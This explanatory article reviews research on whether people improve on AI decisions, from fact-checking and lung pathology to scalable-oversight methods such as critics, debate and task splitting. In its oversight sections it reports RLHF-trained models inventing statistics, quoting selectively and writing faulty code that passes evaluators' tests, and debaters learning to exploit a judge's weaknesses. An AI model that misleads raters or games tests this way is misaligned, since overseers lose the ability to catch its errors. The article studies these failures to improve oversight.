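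A newer synthesis makes it less likely that the shortfall was limited to older AI systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in their earlier review. In the 171 results that included the AI working alone, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues had earlier found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the shortfall might not apply to newer systems.

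The newer synthesis may contain errors because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a smaller review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. They found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they called the evidence preliminary.

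Some researchers think the experiments underestimate how well people can do, because participants get no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first Vaccaro review. The typical study gave people 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), but this estimate comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the studies directly compared people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

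### Where people add accuracy and where they lose it

In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people made good advice worse even though they received feedback. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web, which GPT-4o could not. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, had a chance of winning another $20, and learned the truth after every statement.

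The researchers call the AI's probability that a statement is true x, and had calibrated it so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% were true. Someone who follows the AI answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below. Her chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. If x is 24%, she answers "false" and is right 76% of the time.

V(x) is the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing x. It reflects everything that affects her answer, including what she already knows, how hard she searches and how much weight she gives the AI. She corrects more of the AI's answers than she spoils if V(x) is above max(x, 1 − x), and would do better to copy the AI if it is below. A perfectly rational person would never fall below that level, because she could always copy.

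| AI's probability that the statement is true (x) | Right by following the AI (%) | Right when people decided, V(x) (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76 | 73 |
| 50% | 50 | 62 |
| 57% | 57 | 64 |
| 81% | 81 | 79 |

People beat the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and did worse than it when it was more confident than that. Overall, they were right on 73.5% of statements and the AI on 73.3%. People improved some decisions and made others worse, but these effects nearly cancelled out in the totals.

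Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. They seem to have done this mainly because they overrated their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while weighting the AI's estimate properly would have raised it by only 0.1 points. These figures come from an analysis they did not plan in advance, and depend on assumptions about how people combine evidence.

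The radiologists in Moehring's earlier study mainly underrated the AI rather than overrating their own readings. Telling lay fact-checkers how good the AI is may therefore help them less than showing them how often they are wrong when they feel certain.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests another motive. People responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and approving every answer feels wrong to them even when it would be the most accurate policy. The article describes the result with the German verb *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it.

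### Automating some cases and delegating others

If people help only when the AI is unsure, an organisation could let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the rest. Agarwal and colleagues tested this and other arrangements on new participants in September 2024. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9 |
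| AI if confident, people otherwise | No AI probability for the statement | 74.7 |
| People | One of three rough probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5 |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3 |
| People | No AI probability for the statement | 68.9 |

Dividing the work was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than letting people decide everything with the AI's advice. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

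Showing people the AI's probability on the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. A probability close to 50% is of little use to them. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from sorting the cases rather than from people and the AI working on the same case. Even a statistical model that combined each person's assessment with the AI's in the best possible way reached only 75.3%.

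*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also reports little benefit from assisting people on the hard cases. The researchers gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so low confidence was a useful sign of error. The more effective of two kinds of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance.

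If an organisation lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about, nobody catches its errors in those cases. When the threshold is 95% confidence, up to one in 20 of the AI's decisions will be wrong, so the organisation should still audit a random sample of them.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues favour having a person and the AI decide each case separately, with another person breaking the tie if they disagree. This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, except where people did no better than chance.

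Whether the arrangement also beats the AI alone depends on how accurate the people are. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, each person is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. The arrangement is then right 92.8% of the time. If each person is right on only 70%, the arrangement is right 86.8% of the time, and the organisation would do better to use the AI alone.

### What a better AI leaves for people

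V(x) describes people rather than a particular AI, so Agarwal and colleagues could use it to estimate what would happen with a newer model. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements and combined its probabilities with people's responses from 2024.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything (%) | 73.3 | 80.4 | 86.4 |
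| People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability (%) | 74.1 | 78.3 | 83.0 |
| Best division of the work (%) | 75.7 | 81.1 | 86.7 |
| Share of statements left to people (%) | 45.5 | 14.2 | 13.9 |

With GPT-4o, the best division of work between people and the AI is 2.3 points more accurate than full automation. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the gain is only 0.4 points. People would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but on most of those they are barely better than the AI. If people decided every statement, accuracy would fall by more than three points.

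These are projections, and nobody has yet tested people with the newer model on this task. They assume that people respond to a 60% from GPT-5.6 Sol the same way they did to one from GPT-4o. In 2024, only the people could look things up. When the AI can search too, people are more likely to find information it has already taken into account, so even the 0.4-point advantage may overstate how much they help.

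The model may also have left little room for improvement. The researchers examined 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. If that sample is typical, the model was actually wrong on only about 5% of statements. The participants were members of the public checking facts from an encyclopedia, so the result does not rule out that specialists could help in their own field.

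### Pathologists and a better tool

A trial with specialists can look like a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou to diagnose 658 lung cases from tissue slides. Each pathologist read every case twice, once with an AI tool called PulmoFoundation and once without, in two rounds four weeks apart. Half used the tool in the first round and half in the second.

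The eight pathologists were right 83.2% of the time without the tool and 91.7% with it. All of them improved, and their median time per case fell from 95 seconds to 76. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones 4.4. This is good evidence that the tool helps in a hospital where pathologists will make the diagnosis anyway.

But the tool alone was right 97.7% of the time. The table shows the pathologists' 5,264 final diagnoses when they used it.

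| Tool's answer | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,800 | 344 | 5,144 |
| Wrong | 26 | 94 | 120 |

Compared with accepting every answer from the tool, the pathologists gained 26 correct diagnoses and lost 344. Even the most accurate pathologist, at 96.5%, did worse than the tool.

The tool led them into relatively few new mistakes. They ended up wrong in 344 cases where the tool was right, but in 324 of those they had also been wrong when they read the case without it, so they had mostly failed to accept a correction. They gave the same wrong answer as the tool 93 times, but in 81 of those cases they had also been wrong without it.

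The result does not justify removing the pathologists. The tool's developers had trained it partly on slides from the same hospital, so it might do worse elsewhere. The trial also covered only four kinds of diagnosis. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial also scored lower than their AI, but by only two points when its opinion came first.

The clearest success with a stronger AI comes from legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes people checking whether requests for default judgments (rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit) met a set of requirements. Without help, people did worse than the AI on every requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes and did better than the AI alone on most requirements. One likely reason is that reviewers can often check a requirement against the documents, whereas pathologists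 may disagree about what a slide shows.

### When a second judge adds something

A weaker judge can still improve on a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure how much their clinicians' mistakes overlap with a language model's before adopting it. Clinicians and the model would diagnose the same cases separately, and the hospital would compare their errors. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 80, only the model on 60, and both on 15.

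The model alone would get 925 cases right, and someone who always knew whom to believe would get 985. Always siding with the model settles 80 of the 140 disagreements correctly, so the hospital has to settle at least 81, or about 58%, to beat it. The fact that the clinician makes different errors from the model therefore helps only if somebody can tell which of them is wrong.

Clinicians and models also make the same errors more often than one might expect. If their errors were independent in this example, both would be wrong on about seven cases instead of 15. Amoei and colleagues cite research on mammograms in which the lesions that were hard for radiologists were also hard for AI. Of two equally accurate models, a hospital gains more from the one that fails on cases its clinicians find easy. An update can make a model more accurate but less useful in joint decisions if its remaining errors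 are ones that clinicians also make.

People are more likely to make different errors from an AI if they know something it doesn't. For example, a radiologist who has spoken to the patient may know about a fall that the referral doesn't mention. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how much a person's information overlaps with the AI's, and how far people mistake shared evidence for independent confirmation. It uses both to work out whether the person, the AI or the person with AI advice should decide. Moehring suggests training AI tools to focus on what their users aren't already looking at, even if this makes the tools less accurate on their own.

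The AI's failures also have to be recognisable. In the fact-checking experiment, a probability near 50% marked the statements where people could help. In the lung trial, all of the tool's errors were in the roughly one-third of cases where it was least confident, but the pathologists did not see its confidence. A hospital could have had pathologists concentrate on these low-confidence cases and let the tool decide the rest, but the pathologists would still have needed to do better than the tool on the cases they reviewed. The tool alone was right on 93.8% of the low-confidence cases, and the pathologists were right on 87.0% with its help.

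### Reasons that do not depend on average accuracy

Average accuracy counts all errors equally. The radiologist in the first example corrected 30 wrong answers and made 38 correct ones wrong. If the corrections were all missed bleeds and the new errors all sent healthy patients for another scan, her review is worthwhile as long as missing a bleed is more than about 1.3 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. This is a good reason to review an AI that is better on average, provided the reviewer catches the dangerous errors.

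A hospital may find that hard to establish. Amoei and colleagues point out that if a serious harm occurs in 1% of cases, a hospital has to examine about 1,000 cases to expect ten examples. They recommend setting a stricter limit in advance for errors that the clinician and the model share on such cases. Narrowing the reviewer's job may also help. A pharmacist whose only task is to stop doses far outside the safe range will change few correct doses to wrong ones and can still prevent serious harm. The hospital still has to keep her motivated to look for errors she rarely sees, which costs more as they become rarer.

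An AI that outperforms people today may also fail when conditions change. The AI tool PulmoFoundation predicts from the main tumour whether cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. In tests on past cases, it ranked a patient with spread above a patient without it 97.5% of the time. This fell to 84.9% among consecutive new patients at the same hospital, where the tool wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. Its performance on most other tasks held up.

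It is less certain that an individual checker would notice such a change. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data. Guo and colleagues found the problem with lymph nodes by comparing hundreds of predictions with confirmed diagnoses. Changing conditions are therefore a strong reason to monitor results and keep people who can take over, but a weaker reason to have someone approve every answer.

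Some decisions depend on what people value, so they have no single right answer that a more accurate AI could find. A model may predict better than any doctor how long a patient will live with and without chemotherapy, but whether three extra months are worth the side effects depends on what the patient values, so the decision has to be made with her. A bank likewise has to decide how many honest customers it is willing to block to stop one fraud, though its staff can decide this once, when they set the system's threshold, without reviewing each transaction.

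People may also object to a machine having the final say, however accurate it is. In-Mind's article calls removing people from decisions "impractical, undesirable, and often ethically unacceptable". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that meaningful human control requires a system to respond to human reasons and its behaviour to be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. A system may fail both conditions if a clerk approves hundreds of its recommendations a day.

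Keeping a human decision-maker for the sake of legitimacy can also reduce accuracy. In the lung trial, pathologists using the tool made six more wrong diagnoses per 100 than the tool alone. Patients might reasonably accept the extra errors to have a doctor decide, but nobody can weigh that trade-off unless the hospital measures and publishes the difference in error rates.

The right to contest a decision does not require a person to check every case. When Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a fully automated decision on the basis of a contract or a person's consent, that person can give their point of view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. A lender that automated its high-confidence decisions would therefore still need staff with the authority to change them.

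Someone who hears an appeal is also better placed to improve on the AI than someone who checks its answers using the same file, because the applicant may supply facts that weren't in it. But appeals uncover only the errors that people notice and have a reason to challenge. A patient whose scan was wrongly reported as clear, for example, doesn't know there is an error to appeal.

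## Can AI help people check work they could not do themselves?

People's judgements of AI answers also shape later models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve a wrong answer because it looks right, training rewards whatever made it look right. This can make similar errors more common, whereas a radiologist who misses a tool's error harms one patient.

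Checking AI work gets harder as models take on tasks that their raters could not do. Researchers use the terms "scalable oversight" and "amplified oversight" for methods that use AI to help people supervise AI. These methods include having AI critique an answer, having two AI systems debate, and splitting a task into parts that a person can check. This help is itself AI advice, so it can mislead people or miss the same errors as the system they are checking.

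### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to catch. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage, which they could consult. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write their own tests for it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers from a small language model before and after RLHF.

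| Task | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Training hardly changed how often the answers were right. The model trained to answer questions about a passage invented statistics, quoted the passage selectively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Training rewarded the programming model only for passing the two easiest tests. After training, it wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

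Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model did not receive the passage. When they corrected these faults in one of the two reading set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

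Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with people, so they do not challenge the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. They question whether normal training would produce such models. Because the passages were cut, training could not reward correctness, and sounding convincing was one of the few things the models could still improve. That is a serious flaw in a test of ordinary training, but raters who cannot judge the work at all would create much the same conditions.

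### Critiques, evidence and verdicts

A critic is a model that reads an answer and lists what may be wrong with it. Instead of searching 300 lines of code for a bug, a rater can check whether the critic's complaint about a specific line is justified. But a critic can miss bugs or report ones that don't exist, and making it more thorough tends to produce more false reports. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's CriticGPT found faults better than individual people did, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

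Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied how much of an AI assistant's critique to show raters who were judging whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. The assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers compared unaided raters with nine groups that saw different parts of this output, and focused on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower.

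Raters were more accurate overall than unaided raters (73.3% compared with 69.3%) only when they saw both the search results and the quotations, without the assistant's reasoning or verdicts. When the assistant's verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When its verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

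These gains came on sentences where the assistant's confidence was low. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time. Using its answers where its confidence was high and giving the other sentences to unaided people raised accuracy to 89.3%. Showing those people the quotations raised accuracy further, to 91.3%, which is a clear case of complementary performance.

Some of that last improvement may have come from practice, because many of the raters had done the task before. In a later round, the same arrangement reached 90.3% with more experienced raters working without help. Showing these raters quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Help that suits beginners may therefore need to change as they improve.

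### Two AIs before a human judge

In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a person judges which is right. Each debater writes an opening argument without seeing the other's, then replies over further rounds. Pointing out the flaw in a wrong answer helps the opposing debater's case, so the judge does not have to find it herself. The method depends on her recognising the flaw once it is pointed out, and on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

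Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for the answer researchers assign it, which is wrong about half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debates raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

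The adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. People switched 74.7% of the time when it contradicted their wrong answer (relative AI reliance, RAIR), but kept their answer only 49.3% of the time when it contradicted a right one (relative self-reliance, RSR). People with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with the adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

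A newer experiment used stronger debaters and less familiar subjects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief about the subject. Each person in the main debate condition read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy in this condition rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), but it barely changed among people who had a single adviser instead (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

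The gain from debate could be due to chance. There were two possible answers, so judges who started at 41.3% would have moved towards 50% just by guessing again. Their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance either, because the percentages suggest that only about 90 people were in this condition.

Combining several people's judgements looked more promising. Carro and colleagues recalculated their results as if small groups had voted, giving confident members more weight. The groups' accuracy would have risen from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When people actually discussed the debate in groups, the discussion did not improve accuracy.

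Beating a single adviser is also an easy test, because an ordinary AI system recommends the answer it finds most likely and would be wrong less than half the time on most tasks. Jain and colleagues included a one-round debate in their fact-checking study, in which one version of the assistant's output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not. Raters no longer overrelied on the assistant, but they did no better than unaided raters, even on sentences where the assistant's own verdict was right.

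### When the judge is an AI

In the COVID-19 experiment, people took about 11 minutes to judge one claim through debate, and training a model can require many thousands of judgements. Developers therefore have a reason to use an AI judge, and researchers often use one to test debate cheaply. The next table compares Carro and colleagues' human judges with some of their AI judges, which were not told to hold particular beliefs.

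| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the other changes were statistically significant. These results do not show whether debate would help or hinder people. The AI judges had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so a debate could add little information and could lead them away from correct answers. The people were not experts, and the researchers had chosen subjects that the general public was unlikely to know well.

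An AI judge instructed to hold a false belief is not equivalent to a person who holds it. Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to answer from an assigned point of view but to change it if the arguments were strong enough, so the judges' answers may reflect how they balanced those two instructions. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, while actual people reached 70.1%. A developer who tested a debate system only on such AI judges would have overestimated how accurate people would be.

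Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a weaker AI judged debates while the debaters were being trained. The debaters became more accurate in mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. People have different weaknesses, which debaters trained to persuade them might also learn to exploit. In both experiments with human judges, the debaters were only following written instructions, so the results don't show how people would cope with debaters trained to persuade them.

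### Splitting a task into parts

A person who cannot judge a whole answer may still be able to judge parts of it. In subtask delegation, an AI divides a question into smaller ones, answers each and estimates its confidence. People answer the questions the AI is unsure about, and the AI combines all the answers into a final one. For example, a person helping to check whether a long report is accurate might only have to look up two dates.

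*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model produced about nine subtasks per question and sent a fifth of them to people. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than with unaided work on questions about long texts, 18 points higher on very hard academic questions and 10 points higher on factual questions that required searching, but 42 points lower on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions across eight kinds of task.

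Delegation made no difference on three sets of questions about deception. In some of these sets, people had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously. If a suspicious conversation was about gardening, the model split the task into questions about gardening. None of the subtasks was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people could answer every part correctly and still miss the deception. Checking the parts therefore works only if somebody also checks that together they answer the original question.

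Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested a revised version with 416 raters and 3,957 items, including factual questions, agents' plans and possible cases of deception. They used the most common answer from three raters. In another version of the test, raters saw an AI's three best answers in random order, with reasons. The table gives the percentage of items that raters got right with each kind of help, and the percentage that unaided raters got right on the same items.

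| Help | AI right or wrong | Unaided (%) | With help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers | Wrong | 36.7 | 20.6 |
| Subtasks | Wrong | 36.2 | 21.8 |
| Three answers | All items | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Subtasks | All items | 62.5 | 64.5 |

Raters did better on the items the AI got right, by 7.3 points with three answers and 11.5 with subtasks. But they gave about two-fifths fewer correct answers on the items the AI got wrong, which are the ones a checker is needed for, so overall accuracy barely changed. With subtasks, they also recognised fewer unsafe plans (84.9% instead of 89.7%).

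Delegation often left raters little to work out. On questions about different cultures, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect. The AI systems that helped raters also could not search the web, while the AI working alone could do so for some of the questions, so better-informed help might have done less harm.

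### How developers review an agent's code

Software developers already supervise AI agents that write more code than the developers can comfortably read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 such developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. All regularly used coding agents, and most had programmed for at least seven years.

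The developers did much of their checking before the agent wrote anything. They barred it from deleting certain files, agreed on a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. Here too the task is split, but the developer helps choose the parts and knows what they are for. The developers rarely watched the agent at work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning.

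When the agent had finished, they usually looked at the list of changes, starting with the most important files. How much they read depended on the job. One developer approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. To save time, they also relied on four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done
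- taking passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming summaries, diagrams or the names of functions for anything odd
- trusting the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge, as with an unfamiliar programming language

The amount of code made thorough checking hard to sustain. Developers took longer to understand code they had not written, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Each correction also meant reviewing everything again, because an agent asked to fix one fault might change something elsewhere. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the developers' shortcuts in checking necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

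Interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Relying on tests can fail, though: in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, evaluators accepted faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The risk is greater if the agent also writes the tests, because it may misunderstand the task in the same way when writing the program and the tests. One developer felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers, which is reasonable only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

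### When a second AI adds something

Suppose an agent writes 100 faulty programs, and a reviewer working alone would catch 40 of them. If a critic flags 70, she catches more even if she checks only those. But if the critic shares most of the agent's blind spots, it may flag only 30, and a reviewer who checks only those will catch fewer faults than she would alone. If she also reviews the other 70 and still catches 40% of them, she finds 28 more, for a total of 58. The critic's value therefore depends on how much its errors overlap with the agent's and on whether she still reviews the programs it doesn't flag.

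People are more likely than a second AI to make different errors from the first. Shi and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.41 between unaided people and an AI, and at 0.60 between two AI systems from different companies. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78% to 79% of items when choosing between a person and an AI, and on 75% when choosing between the two AIs.

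Showing people an AI's answers makes their errors less independent of the AI's. Raters working unaided were wrong on 63% of the items that the AI got wrong, and this rose to 79% when they saw its three best answers. Asking people to record a judgement before they see any help could keep their errors more independent, but this is no use to someone who cannot attempt the task.

Independence is also hard to prove. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. They suggest that a hospital should reject a model if it and the clinicians are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. With the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass this test in only 3% of 1,000-case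 audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. Using a model from another company is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Independence matters less when people can check the evidence themselves. Jain and colleagues' software guaranteed that every quotation came word for word from the web page it cited. A rater could judge whether the quotation supported the sentence without trusting the assistant's verdict, which may be why quotations did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong. As with any checkable answer, this works only if judging the evidence is easier than doing the task.

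A genuine quotation can mislead if the AI leaves out others that contradict it. Wen and colleagues' trained model defended wrong answers with selected passages, which made errors hard to spot even for evaluators who checked the quotations against the text. Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web, so they had a chance to find what the assistant had omitted, but a rater with three minutes and a passage thousands of words long has much less chance.
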